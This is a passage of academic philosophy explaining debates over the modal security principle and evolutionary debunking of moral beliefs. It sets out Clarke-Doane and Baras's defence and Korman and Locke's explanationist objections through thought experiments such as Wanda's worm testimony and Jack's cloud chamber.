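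Morris, another student, reads Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* and concludes that none of his moral beliefs is justified. If Clarke-Doane is right, the evolutionary facts in the book give Morris no good reason to doubt that his beliefs are safe or sensitive. Yet he has done his best with the arguments, so it seems reasonable for him to become less confident.

The reply depends on what convinced him. If he believed that moral beliefs are insensitive because Joyce, an expert, said so, he has a reason to doubt their sensitivity, though a misleading one. If he accepted an argument that beliefs can lose their justification even when they are safe and sensitive, he is like a student who reads Descartes, decides that justification requires infallibility, and stops believing that he has hands. The student's belief was still justified.

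The comparison with Descartes works only if modal security is true, so it can't be used to support the principle. The reply about expert testimony also has an odd consequence. A realist who has read and trusts Joyce but has never heard of Clarke-Doane may have lost her justification for her moral beliefs, and might get it back by reading Clarke-Doane's reply.

### Jan asks about prime numbers

The more serious counterexamples involve beliefs that could not easily have been different about truths that could not have been different either.

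Jan relies on a computer to identify prime numbers, and he has good reason to trust it. He then learns that the machine was stuck for the last ten numbers he entered, and would have returned "prime" whatever they were. All ten are in fact prime. Jan should clearly stop relying on those answers. But the ten numbers are necessarily prime, and the stuck machine could not easily have given any other answer. So his beliefs seem safe and sensitive, and his discovery seems to give him no reason to doubt that they are.

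Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that safety also covers similar propositions, as it did for the woman with the bad rule for tips. Jan could easily have entered 91, which is 7 × 13. The machine would have answered "prime", and he would have believed it. So his discovery does give him reason to doubt that his beliefs are safe.

A critic might try to repair the example by supposing that Jan could not easily have entered any other numbers, perhaps because he was working through a list from his teacher, who only ever sets primes. If Jan knows this about his teacher, he has another reason to think the numbers are prime, and the news about the machine doesn't undermine his beliefs. If he doesn't know it, the list could, for all he knows, have included composite numbers, so he has reason to doubt that his beliefs are safe, even though they are. Modal security gives the right result in both cases because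 it concerns what he has reason to doubt.

When Clarke-Doane first discussed an example like this in 2016, the machine sorted sentences into logically valid and invalid ones, and it was stuck on "valid" for the last five. He replied that we could easily have had a false belief of the same kind, namely a belief about logical validity. This assumes that beliefs about validity form a kind and that "the last belief the machine gave me" does not. He admitted that the principle may fail without a principled reason for this distinction. The later version avoids talk of kinds but relies on the notion of similar propositions for the same purpose.

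### Aya's computer

In the next example, which Clarke-Doane and Baras base on one by David Faraci, Aya also relies on a computer to tell her which numbers are prime, but she could not have asked it about other numbers. In every possible world she consults it and it gives the same answers, all of them correct. She then learns that the computer has been using a random number generator. Some philosophers think that this undermines her beliefs, although neither her beliefs nor the truths could have been different.

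As stated, the example has a flaw, because if Aya could not have believed anything else, then perhaps she can't be at fault for continuing to believe it. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore add some possible worlds in which she has no opinion about the numbers, but none in which she has the opposite opinion. They then give two replies.

The first concerns how to describe her method. If it is "consulting a computer that gives the same answers in every possible world", it can't lead her to false beliefs. If it is "trusting a random number generator about mathematics", it is a terrible method. People may well feel that Aya should give up her beliefs because they have the second description in mind. But Clarke-Doane and Baras appeal to nearby worlds in which Aya uses an ordinary random number generator to find primes, and the example rules out such worlds. They would have to count instead what happens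 to other people who trust such devices, or to Aya when she uses one on other subjects.

Their other reply, that the example makes no sense, is more convincing. Stipulating that something is necessary doesn't make it so. Aya doesn't necessarily use a computer to find primes, since she could use a pencil. And a device that named only primes in every possible world would not be a random number generator. If Aya gets misleading evidence that it is one, that is evidence that it could easily have named composite numbers, which gives her a reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe.

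But a critic doesn't need to make the beliefs the same in every possible world, because safety concerns only nearby worlds. Suppose this time that the magician who hypnotised Connie into believing that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen didn't choose the claim at random. It was the first line of a song his mother used to sing, and he had planned for years to implant it in somebody. He has no idea whether it is true. This case is easy to imagine, and Connie's belief is safe, because the claim is a necessary truth and the magician could not easily have implanted a different one. But if she learns all this and has no other evidence about methane, she should surely stop believing it.

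Clarke-Doane and Baras have a general answer to such cases. If Connie could easily have come to have a false belief in this way, her discovery gives her reason to doubt that her belief is safe. If she could not, it is hard to see why remote possibilities should worry her. But Connie has an obvious worry about the actual case. The magician's reason for choosing the claim was no guide to whether it is true, so for all she knows it is false. Since a false belief isn't safe, this gives her reason to doubt that her belief is safe, which is enough for the plain version of modal security. The 2016 version requires that her doubts about safety be what undermines the belief, and here they seem to follow from her doubt that it is true. Clarke-Doane and Baras could still describe her method as "believing what hypnotists tell you", which could easily lead people into error.

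### How to describe a method

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised the generality problem in 1998 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The problem is how to describe the method behind a belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras find it useful because it makes counterexamples to modal security hard to construct. Whenever a critic describes someone whose belief is undermined but safe, a defender can look for a description of the method under which the belief is unsafe.

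Clarke-Doane and Baras admit in a note that this makes modal security less effective against debunkers than one might hope, because there will always be some description of how we form our moral beliefs on which those beliefs are unsafe. But this doesn't vindicate debunkers, because there will also always be a description on which our moral beliefs are safe, if they are true. They add that Harman's point gives us no reason to doubt the safety of our moral beliefs on *any* description of the method.

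This last claim may be too strong. Aya thought she was using a program that tests for primes, and she learned that her method was something else. The same could happen to a realist. Suppose she thinks that she recognises moral truths by a special kind of insight, and that slaveholders lacked it. On this view they used a different method, so their mistakes don't make her beliefs unsafe. She then becomes convinced that the best explanation of her moral beliefs involves only her feelings and upbringing. She now has reason to describe her method as relying on the feelings her upbringing gave her, and the slaveholders used that method too.

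Clarke-Doane and Baras could fairly reply that the history of slavery provides most of her reason for doubt, and that Harman's point alone would not have troubled her. But the history didn't trouble her either until she changed her mind about her method. Harman's point and the history of slavery could together give her a reason for doubt that neither would give her alone.

### The scientist's die

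Some philosophers think a belief is justified by how likely it is to be true, given the believer's evidence. If so, evidence can undermine a belief only by giving the believer reason to doubt that it is true. Clarke-Doane and Baras consider whether this makes their principle pointless.

In their example, a mad scientist rolls a die to decide whether to turn you into a brain in a vat, and will leave you alone only if he rolls a six. He rolls a six, and you later learn all this. You could easily have been a brain in a vat, falsely believing that you have hands. But you have no reason to stop believing that you have them, because you know how the die landed.

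If you had learned about the plan but not the result, you would have had a very good reason to doubt your belief. The belief would have been no less safe than before, but less likely to be true on your evidence.

The die example weakens the first argument for modal security. If you can learn that a belief is unsafe and remain perfectly justified in holding it, safety seems more like a rough guide to truth than a requirement for justification. The example isn't a counterexample to the principle, though, because modal security doesn't imply that every unsafe belief is undermined. The belief may not even be unsafe, if a brain in a vat forms beliefs by a different method.

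The plain version of modal security follows from the view that only truth matters. A reason to doubt that a belief is true is also a reason to doubt that it is safe, because a false belief is unsafe. The principle would then be true, but we could ignore it and ask whether the evidence makes the belief less likely to be true. Clarke-Doane and Baras try to give it more substance by requiring a *direct* reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive, and they add a recursive clause to deal with indirect doubts.

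A debunker who thinks only truth matters still has to explain, without assuming her conclusion, why learning Harman's point should make someone less confident that slavery is wrong.

### Astrologers and theologians

Clarke-Doane considers whether modal security would protect too much. Suppose an astrologer believes that the basic truths of astrology are necessary, and that he could not easily have believed in any other system. If we let him assume that his beliefs are true and were justified to begin with, learning where they came from won't undermine them.

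Clarke-Doane doubts that an astrologer could show all this. Astrologers in China and Europe developed very different systems, which suggests that the astrologer could easily have held different beliefs. A theologian might do better if she held that truths about God are necessary and argued that human nature makes belief in God almost inevitable.

Clarke-Doane thinks that if such cases seem absurd, the mistake is to let the astrologer assume that his beliefs are justified and true. Field and other critics grant the realist about mathematics or morality the same assumption, because they want an argument that she will have to accept. If modal security is true, this grants too much, and critics would do better to ask why anyone should think the beliefs were justified in the first place. The realist's position is also less comfortable than it may seem, because although she can show that learning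 the origins of her moral beliefs doesn't make them less justified, a theologian might be able to show the same about religious beliefs.

In his paper on debunking arguments, Clarke-Doane calls the principle's truth "uncertain". He also thinks refuting it would not be enough to revive the reliability challenge, because a critic would still have to say what sort of explanation of our reliability is missing and why its absence should make us give up our beliefs.

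### Knowing what you ought to do

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) discusses a 2025 book in which Timothy Williamson argues that we know many mind-independent truths about what is good and what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane agrees that realism of this sort is defensible, and even "cheap". But he denies that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do, so he thinks even a realist who has moral knowledge lacks something she wanted from it.

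Clarke-Doane thinks that there is another property much like the one we refer to with "ought", which he calls "ought-twin". The name comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people's moral words refer to different properties from ours. Suppose that you ought to kill one person to save five others, but you ought-twin *not* to. These two claims don't contradict each other, and you could know both and still have to decide whether to kill the one.

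Clarke-Doane agrees with the natural answer that you ought to do what you ought to do, whatever you ought-twin to do, but points out that you also ought-twin to do what you ought-twin to do.

A realist might reply that "ought" refers to a more fundamental property than "ought-twin" does, as it would on Dunaway's account of reference magnets. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more fundamental property, perhaps because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. We would not conclude that its members have better taste. And if calling a property fundamental already implies that we should be guided by it, the same problem arises again, because being fundamental will have a twin too.

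The realist might instead reply that knowing you ought to kill the one just *is* having settled what to do, so there is no further question. Clarke-Doane responds that if "settled" describes a fact, there is also a fact about what is settled-twin. If it expresses a commitment to act, then your commitment settles the matter rather than your knowledge. This second option is close to non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are basically attitudes or plans rather than beliefs about facts.

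He suspects that moral knowledge may not even be necessary for deciding what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him. It isn't clear that you also need to know that helping him would be good.

If Clarke-Doane is right, the doctor with a dying patient is in much the same position under ordinary realism as under full-blooded platonism about morality. Even if a realist showed that the doctor's moral beliefs are safe, sensitive and fully explained, the doctor would still have to decide what to do.

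The argument also affects the debate about modal security, because Clarke-Doane applies it to every kind of "ought", including the one about what we ought to believe. We ought to give up a belief that evidence undermines, but there will be a counterpart of that "ought" by which we should keep it. Anyone who concludes that moral facts matter less than realists thought should be ready to say the same of facts about which beliefs are justified.

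## Testimony about worms: is modal security strong enough to protect moral beliefs?

Korman and Locke argue that modal security does not protect realists, as it seemed to, from critics whose only objection is disconnection, the claim that no moral fact explains any moral belief. They pose a dilemma. If a version of modal security gives the right results in everyday cases of undermining, a debunker can accept it and still hold that disconnection undermines our moral beliefs. If a version rules this out, it gives the wrong result in some everyday case.

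### Abe, Ben and Cas

Wanda wonders whether worms are insects. (They aren't.) Abe tells her that they are. She doesn't know whether to trust him, so she asks Ben. Ben vouches for Abe, and she comes to believe that worms are insects. Later Cas, whom she has overwhelming reason to trust, tells her that Ben can't be trusted.

Wanda should now stop believing that worms are insects. Cas's testimony undermines her belief, although it isn't evidence about worms and doesn't show that Abe is unreliable. Abe may well be reliable, but Ben's word was Wanda's only reason for trusting him.

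Clarke-Doane and Baras devised a version of this case themselves, without worms, while trying to say which reasons for doubt count. They distinguish direct reasons from indirect ones. If Ben had told Wanda that worms aren't insects, she would have had a direct reason to doubt that they are. If he had told her that Abe is unreliable, she would have had only an indirect reason to doubt that worms are insects, but a direct reason to doubt that a belief based on Abe's word is safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore considered requiring undermining evidence to give a direct reason to doubt that a belief is safe or sensitive. Cas's testimony is a counterexample, because it bears directly on Ben's word and only indirectly on Abe's. They accepted this and revised their principle.

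### Defeat that spreads upward

Before that revision, Korman and Locke consider a simpler principle, Basic Security. They call a belief secure if it is both safe and sensitive. Basic Security holds that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the believer without justification for thinking that the belief is secure. This fits Wanda's case, because Ben's word was her only reason to think she could safely believe Abe. One might object that young children have justified beliefs without ever wondering whether those beliefs are secure. Korman and Locke would reply that a child can have justification for thinking something without thinking it.

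They find Basic Security highly plausible, and they think it does justice to both of the motives that Clarke-Doane and Baras gave for modal security. But a debunker can accept it too:

1. Suppose, as she claims, that learning of disconnection undermines our moral beliefs. Then it undermines Dan's belief that promises create obligations.
2. Dan has two reasons for thinking that this belief is safe. Promises create obligations in all nearby worlds, and evolution would have disposed him to think so in all of them.
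3. The claim that promises create obligations in all nearby worlds is itself a moral belief, which Dan holds because it seems self-evident or because he has an intuition that it is true. So disconnection undermines that claim as well.
4. Dan is therefore no longer justified in thinking that his belief about promises is safe.
5. So disconnection meets the condition that Basic Security sets.

Korman and Locke call this "defeat trickles up", where defeat is the loss of justification from undermining or rebutting evidence. Similarly, a historian who learns that a letter is a forgery loses her justification for believing what it reports and anything she inferred from it. Schechter made a related point in 2018.

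Dan might try to leave the moral belief out of his reasoning. He could still claim that if promises create obligations, they do so necessarily, which even someone who doubts that there are any obligations could accept. He could also still claim that he was almost bound to think that they do. These claims imply that his belief is safe if it is true, but also that he was almost bound to be wrong if it is false. To conclude that he is safe from error, he has to add that promises do create obligations.

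Korman and Locke don't see where else Dan could get a reason. They find it incredible that someone could just see that a moral belief is safe without relying on any moral belief. An oracle like Schechter's could give Dan independent evidence by telling him that his moral beliefs are highly reliable, but he hasn't met one.

In an earlier paper, Korman and Locke discuss Clarke-Doane's thought about beliefs that we judge almost bound to be true. They point out that you can threaten such a judgement either by giving someone reason to think it false or by taking away her reasons for making it. Disconnection gives Dan no reason to think that his moral beliefs were not bound to be true. But if it undermines the moral beliefs from which he inferred that they were, he can no longer tell whether they were.

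### Evidence that a belief is not secure

To stop the debunker, a version of modal security has to prevent defeat from spreading upward like this. Rebutting Security does so with a stricter condition, that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives the believer reason to think the belief is not secure. Clarke-Doane's 2015 wording was close to this. Disconnection doesn't meet the condition. A debunker thinks we should take no view on whether our moral beliefs are secure, and Korman and Locke say she should concede that they may well be secure if they are true.

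But Rebutting Security also wrongly implies that Wanda can go on believing that worms are insects. What Cas has told her is compatible with Abe being reliable, so she has no reason to think that her belief is not secure. Korman and Locke think this result shows that the requirement is too strong. If it matters whether Wanda is justified in thinking her belief secure, losing that justification should be enough to undermine the belief.

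Clarke-Doane and Baras agree that Cas's testimony undermines the belief, but this fits awkwardly with another part of their paper. They imagine someone who believes a mathematical claim because a website states it, and who has no reason to think the website reliable or unreliable. His belief seems unjustified, which suggests that a justified belief needs more than the absence of reasons to doubt its safety. They reply that we are probably imagining a sham website, which would give him a reason for doubt. But if the absence of such reasons were enough, Wanda could have believed Abe before she spoke to Ben, and she could go on believing him after Cas discredits Ben. To avoid this result, they have to say that not knowing whether to trust someone is itself a reason to doubt that believing him is safe.

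### Beliefs about beliefs

Cas gives Wanda no reason to think her belief about worms is insecure. But suppose Wanda also believes, on Ben's word, that her belief about worms is secure. Cas does give her a reason to think this second belief is insecure, since Ben can't be trusted.

Iterated Security makes use of this by considering an endless series of claims: that your belief is secure, that your belief in its security is secure, and so on. On this principle, evidence undermines your original belief only if it gives you reason to think that one of these claims is false. Cas's testimony gives Wanda such a reason, so the principle yields the right result. To find out whether it would stop a debunker, we would have to check whether disconnection gives us reason to think that any claim in the series is false. Korman and Locke leave this to the reader because they think the principle fails anyway.

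Most people never form beliefs about whether their beliefs are secure. Norma has the same conversations with Abe, Ben and Cas as Wanda does, but she never considers whether her belief about worms is secure. Cas's testimony undermines her belief just as it undermined Wanda's. Yet it gives her no reason to think that Abe is unreliable, and she has no belief that her belief about worms is secure for Cas to discredit. Iterated Security therefore implies that she can go on believing that worms are insects. A defender could ask instead whether the belief that her belief about worms is secure *would* itself be secure if Norma formed it on Ben's word. This would handle Norma's case, but the principle would still have another problem.

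The problem is that beliefs about sensitivity are almost always insensitive. You believe that you have hands, and perhaps that this belief is sensitive. If it were not sensitive, your senses would still seem to be working properly, so you would still think it was sensitive. Your belief that the first belief is secure is therefore not secure. The same is true of nearly everything you believe, but learning this gives you no reason to stop believing that you have hands. So security at this higher level seems unimportant, yet Clarke-Doane and Baras argued for modal security on the ground that undermining evidence must bear on something important. A defender could drop sensitivity and require only safety, but Korman and Locke think that a case about a cloud chamber refutes that version.

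### A chain that need not end

Clarke-Doane and Baras finally adopted a principle that Korman and Locke call Recursive Security. It lets evidence undermine a belief either by giving a direct reason to doubt that the belief is secure or by undermining the belief that it is secure. Cas gives Wanda a direct reason to doubt beliefs based on Ben's word. Wanda relied on Ben's word in judging that her belief about worms was secure, so Cas's testimony undermines that judgement, and the principle therefore allows it to undermine her belief about worms too.

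Recursive Security doesn't stop a debunker. If disconnection undermines Dan's moral beliefs, it also undermines his belief that they are secure, which is all the principle requires.

Clarke-Doane and Baras intended something stricter. They explain that there must be a chain of undermining evidence that ends in a direct reason to doubt safety or sensitivity, but their wording doesn't guarantee that the chain ends. If disconnection undermines Dan's belief that his moral belief is secure, it must either give a direct reason to doubt that this second belief is secure, or undermine a third belief, that the second is secure. A debunker can always undermine a further belief, because every belief in the series depends on the same moral beliefs, so she never has to produce a direct reason for doubt.

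Korman and Locke suspect that Clarke-Doane and Baras meant to defend Direct Iterated Security. On this version, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a direct reason to doubt one of the claims in the endless series.

### What makes a reason direct?

Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that it is hard to define a direct reason. Suppose witnesses testify that they saw you commit a robbery in Tiberias. If you prove that you were in Sepphoris at the time, this seems to be a direct reason to think you innocent. If you prove that the witnesses were in Sepphoris, this seems to be an indirect reason, because it only discredits them. But your alibi clears you only if the robbery took place in Tiberias and nobody can be in both towns at once. Discrediting the witnesses also helps to clear you if we add that most people had nothing to do with the robbery. Since both reasons need further premises, the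 difference between them may only be one of degree. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that it may then sometimes be indeterminate whether evidence meets their condition, but they think this is a problem for everyone who distinguishes undermining from rebutting evidence.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a reason to doubt a claim. Suppose your source for the claim that there is sulphur on Mars turns out to be unreliable. Korman and Locke don't count this as a reason to doubt the claim, because they use the phrase only for reasons, however weak, to think a claim false. On that usage, Direct Iterated Security gets Norma's case wrong, as Iterated Security did. So, to give the principle its best chance, they adopt Clarke-Doane and Baras's usage, on which a reason not to believe a claim is enough.

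They also suggest defining a reason to doubt a claim as direct if it doesn't work only by giving you reason to doubt some other claim. On this definition, Direct Iterated Security fails in another case. Abe tells Norma that worms are insects, and this time Ben is not involved. Cas then tells her that Abe was bribed to say it by someone who neither knew nor cared whether it was true. This plainly undermines her belief. But it gives her reason to doubt that her belief is secure only by giving her reason to doubt that Abe was telling her what he really thought. The reason is therefore indirect, and the principle wrongly implies that her belief survives.

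One repair is to exclude only the kind of indirect reason that a debunker uses. Evidence would then fail to undermine a belief if it cast doubt on the belief's security only by giving reason not to hold that very belief. This version gets the bribery case right, because Norma's doubts come from what she has learned about Abe. But Korman and Locke think a debunker can avoid this restriction. She can argue that disconnection also undermines Dan's belief that he has any obligations at all, and that this casts doubt on the security of his belief about promises. So disconnection doesn't cast that doubt *only* by undermining the belief about promises.

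A defender could close this loophole by excluding doubts that arise through any moral belief. That would stop the debunker but bring back something like Clarke-Doane's 2016 version, which relied on the word "by". Korman and Locke think that version has counterexamples of its own. They also ask why anyone who wasn't trying to stop debunkers would prefer a stronger principle to Basic Security. Schechter and Jack Woods both argued in 2018 that the stronger principles lack support.

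### What each side has shown

The argument about Basic Security assumes that disconnection undermines our moral beliefs, which the realist denies. It therefore can't show that disconnection undermines them, and Korman and Locke don't claim that it does. They want to show that a debunker can accept the principle without changing her mind, but a realist can too. If disconnection leaves Dan's moral beliefs justified, Dan can still use them to argue that they are safe. Basic Security is compatible with both positions, so it gives no reason to choose between them.

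Clarke-Doane and Baras argued that disconnection gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe *if they are true*, and Korman and Locke largely grant this. Here Dan and Wanda differ in a way that none of the five principles captures. Supposing that promises do create obligations, Dan has as much reason as ever to think that he could not easily have gone wrong about them. But even supposing that worms are insects, Wanda has no reason, after talking to Cas, to think that she could not easily have gone wrong by believing Abe.

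A defender could therefore propose that evidence undermines a belief only if it removes the believer's justification for thinking that the belief, if true, would be safe. This principle would give the right results for Wanda and Norma, and it would block the debunker's argument. So the worm cases don't rule out every principle that would protect the realist.

This proposal, however, handles Connie's case badly when the claim about methane came from a song. She should stop believing the claim, even though she can still think that her belief would be safe if the claim were true. A defender would again have to describe Connie's method more broadly.

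The debunker can't refute Dan just by objecting that he argues in a circle when he uses his moral beliefs to show that they are safe. Korman and Locke reject this objection in their earlier paper, although they side with the debunker against replies like Dan's. If we could never rely on a belief that somebody disputes, one conversation with a thorough sceptic would leave all our beliefs unjustified. If we could never trust a source without independent evidence of its reliability, we could not begin to trust our eyes or our memories. Korman and Locke accept that people may trust their moral judgement by default, as they trust their senses, until something defeats that trust. But they think disconnection defeats it directly, without first giving us reason to doubt that our beliefs are safe. If they are right, Dan's moral beliefs lose their justification before he can use them to show that they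 are safe.

Clarke-Doane had already written in 2017 that the force of debunking arguments depends on whether information can undermine all our beliefs of a kind without giving us direct reason to doubt that they are modally secure. The worm cases don't show that disconnection can do this. Cas discredits something that Wanda relied on, whereas Dan may never have relied on the idea that moral facts shaped his opinions. This defence is incomplete, because learning about the red lamp undermines someone's belief that a surface is red even if she never thought about the lighting. But a debunker still has to explain why learning of disconnection is like learning about the lamp.

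## Cloud chambers and matching charges: must moral facts explain moral beliefs?

If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a surface, you can no longer assume that the surface looks red because it is red. Explanationists think that learning where any belief came from, including a moral one, undermines it when the believer is no longer entitled to think that a suitable explanatory link connects it with the truth. If Dan accepts that no moral fact explains his moral beliefs, he can't suppose that he believes promises create obligations because they do create them. Modalists such as Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that safety and sensitivity are what matter, and that a missing explanatory link is a problem only if it casts doubt on one of them.

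Explanationists and modalists agree about most everyday cases. Korman and Locke imagine someone who asks a toy fortune-telling ball who has a crush on her. When she realises that nobody's feelings affected its answers, she should stop believing them. Explanationists say this is because her beliefs have no explanatory link to the facts, and modalists say it is because the ball could easily have given her wrong answers. To choose between the views, we need beliefs that lack this link but still seem safe and sensitive. Moral beliefs may be like that, but the dispute is about them, so Korman and Locke look for examples elsewhere.

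### Jack and the Martians

Lois has a powerful intuition that Goldbach's conjecture is true (it states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes). She then watches a video in which a hypnotist flips a coin to decide whether to make the conjecture seem true or false to her. She should obviously give up her belief, even though she could point out that if the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so her belief is trivially sensitive. Modalists can explain why she should give it up by pointing out that the coin could easily have landed the other way, which makes her belief unsafe.

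Clarke-Doane and Baras's example of a logical truth believed on the basis of a coin flip is similar. Explanationists can accept that the explanation of this belief implies that the belief is true, because implying something is different from explaining it. The fact that the coin landed heads implies every logical truth, but no logical truth explains why the coin landed heads. The belief is unsafe and also lacks an explanatory link, so the example fits both views.

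Korman and Locke therefore construct a case without a coin. Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device in which passing particles leave visible trails, and believes that a proton caused it. He has never studied physics. Some Martians, who had convinced him that they were much cleverer than he was, told him that protons cause such streaks. They hadn't studied physics either, and said "proton" because they liked the sound of the word. We can suppose that a deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have said anything else. When Jack learns all this, he defends his belief as follows:

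1. Protons cause streaks like this one.
2. The laws of nature ensure that they do, so this could not easily have been false.
3. Given what Martians are like, he could not easily have believed anything else about the streaks.
4. His belief is therefore safe.

This defence is hopeless, even though Jack relies on his belief in just the way a realist relies on hers when she argues that her moral beliefs are safe. Korman and Locke think the natural explanation for its failure is that Jack has admitted that he believes what he does for reasons unconnected with what causes the streaks. If so, the lack of such a connection can undermine a belief without giving the believer any reason to think it is unsafe.

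Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, tell a similar story about a necessary truth. Fred seems to remember hearing from a mathematician that someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but he actually heard it from a member of the Fermat Society. The society is a group of Fermat's descendants who have no idea whether a proof exists and hope to profit from the theorem's fame. They chose Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia. They always convince the people they target, so Fred could not easily have avoided believing the theorem, and the theorem could not have been false. But once he learns where he heard it, he should stop believing it unless he has other evidence.

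Neora's story, from the 2020 paper, is closer to the evolutionary one. She has clear intuitions that there is an all-powerful deity, but then learns that she is part of a computer simulation. Its designers found that no simulated creature became conscious unless they gave it a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. The deity, if it exists, had nothing to do with this. Neora could not easily have lacked the belief, because without it she would not have existed as a thinking creature. And the deity, if it exists, presumably could not easily have failed to exist. So her belief seems safe to her, but it would be irrational for her to keep it.

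### How broadly to describe a method

Modalists can reply that Jack's belief is unsafe on the full definition of safety, which also covers similar questions. If he had asked the Martians what causes lightning, they would have given him whichever answer sounded nicest. Korman and Locke accept that this reply may deal with some of their cases, depending on how we describe the method of forming the belief. Fred's method could be described as believing what people tell him, believing members of the Fermat Society, or believing people with ulterior motives. They leave it to modalists to find a way of describing methods that gives the right result in every case.

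Clarke-Doane and Baras also suspected that the story of Aya's computer is incoherent. But they can't dismiss every such case that way, because their own defence of moral beliefs describes one, in which evolution makes us almost certain to believe necessary truths that play no part in explaining our beliefs. If this makes sense for a whole species, we should be able to tell a simple story in which it is true of one person, and ask whether she should keep her belief.

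Neora's is such a story. A modalist could describe her method as believing whatever suits the designers of a simulation, and that method could easily lead people into error. But then a debunker can describe our method of forming moral beliefs as believing whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants. If the modalist objects that this description is too broad, because it covers hive-bees and bonobos, Neora can object that the description of her method is also too broad, because it covers simulations with different designers. The reply therefore saves modalism from the counterexample only by making moral beliefs harder to defend.

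Clarke-Doane and Baras also explain why a missing explanatory link seems to matter. When you see a computer on your desk, the computer helps to explain your belief, and the belief is also safe and sensitive. They think we come to treat the link as valuable in itself because it usually accompanies safety and sensitivity, although it is only a sign of these properties, which are what we really care about. Korman and Locke reverse this claim. On their view, which they call Explanation First, doubts about safety or sensitivity undermine a belief only when they suggest that the link is missing.

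Explanation First accounts well for the mad scientist's die. Once you know that he rolled a six, you know that your hands help to explain why you believe you have them. It also handles the papier-mâché barns, because Korman and Locke's principles concern what you are entitled to think about the explanatory link between your belief and the facts. If you see a real barn in a region full of fakes, the barn explains your belief, although many philosophers deny that you know it is a barn. But once you learn about the fakes, you can't tell whether you are looking at a barn, so you aren't entitled to think that one explains your belief.

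### Sunrises, butterflies and ravens

Explanationists still have to say what the link is. On the simplest principle Korman and Locke consider, if someone believes that her belief that p neither explains nor results from the fact that p, she is rationally committed to giving up her belief that p. This is much too strict, since tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain why you expect it. Alvin Goldman noticed a similar problem for causal theories in 1967. If you see a fire in the fireplace, you can infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney, but the smoke has no effect on your belief.

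In 2020 they proposed that it is enough if some facts *from the same domain* explain the belief. For example, facts about earlier sunrises explain your belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. But a non-naturalist who accepts disconnection thinks that no facts about right and wrong explain her beliefs about right and wrong, so she would have to give up those beliefs.

The principle runs into trouble because every fact belongs to many domains. Tomorrow's sunrise, for example, is a future event, and no future event explains your belief that the sun will rise. If a belief needed a link with every domain it belongs to, you would have to stop expecting the sunrise. Suppose instead that a link with one domain is enough. Korman and Locke describe Nysha, who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then discovers that the author made everything up without any contact with the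 country. Some fact about Namibia still helps explain her belief, because the author's use of the name goes back to people who named the real place. The principle would therefore let her keep the belief.

*An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* makes a related objection on behalf of non-naturalists. It argues that the 2020 principle is implausible on a narrow reading and doesn't defeat non-naturalism on a wide one. A wide reading might help non-naturalists because, if the belief that it is good to feed one's children belongs to the domain of facts about children and food, such facts do explain why people hold it.

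Another repair is to allow a common explanation. The past positions and movements of the sun and the earth explain both why the sun will rise tomorrow and why you expect it to. Non-naturalists like this version because they can say that feeding children keeps them alive, which explains both why it is good and why natural selection led us to think so. But it needs some limit on what counts as a common explanation. Otherwise the Big Bang would count, since it helps to explain both why there are butterflies in Namibia and why Nysha thinks there are.

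Korman and Locke's main objection uses a variation on the cloud chamber in which Jack learns from a reliable source that someone has just fired a proton through a chamber. Without looking, he infers that there is a streak in it, because he still relies on the principle that protons leave streaks. (In the 2021 version, a mad neuroscientist who simply liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak" implanted the principle in him.) The firing of the proton explains both the streak and Jack's belief, but when he learns where he got the principle, he should give up the belief.

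The moral explanation has the same gap. The fact that feeding children keeps them alive explains why feeding them is good only if survival is good, just as Jack can infer a streak from the proton only if protons leave streaks. So the non-naturalist needs to explain how she came to be right that survival is good. If that is a basic truth that nothing else explains, nothing can explain both it and her belief in it. A common explanation can therefore account for the match between fact and belief about feeding children, but not the match about the value of survival.

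Korman and Locke settle on the principle that a belief is defeated if the believer isn't entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons for it support it, given everything else she ought to accept. They need the phrase "treats as reasons" because of cases like Sonya's. She sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position and concludes that the lights in the room are on, but then learns that the switch controls another room. If the lights are on, they may well help to explain her belief, since she needed light to read the label. But she treated the position of the switch, not the lights, as her reason, and she now knows that the switch is irrelevant.

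This principle gives sensible results about the future and about generalisations. Someone who has seen hundreds of ravens can reasonably believe that all ravens are black, although the ravens she has never seen had no influence on her. Her reasons are the ravens she has seen, and they support the belief. Nysha's reason was what the book said, which gives her no support once she knows that the author invented it.

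The principle's implications for morality are less clear. Dan's reason for believing that he has to go to lunch is that he promised. For Korman and Locke, one fact supports another only if no substantive assumption has to connect them, so his promise doesn't support the belief without the assumption that promises create obligations. He believes that assumption because it seems true to him. Since moral facts have no influence on what seems true to him, explanationists will say that its seeming true doesn't support it. A realist can say that it does until Dan learns that his judgement is unreliable. The final principle therefore doesn't settle the main disagreement, although it makes it clearer.

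### When a true belief is a coincidence

The coin-flipped logical truth also causes trouble for Korman and Locke's final principle. Suppose a student accepts such a claim as a logical truth on an authority's word, then learns about the coin. Korman and Locke allow her to rely on her belief while she asks whether her reasons support it. She can then argue that any logical truth follows from every statement, so the authority's statement supports her belief as strongly as any reason could. She ought to give the belief up, but the principle doesn't imply this unless support requires more than entailment.

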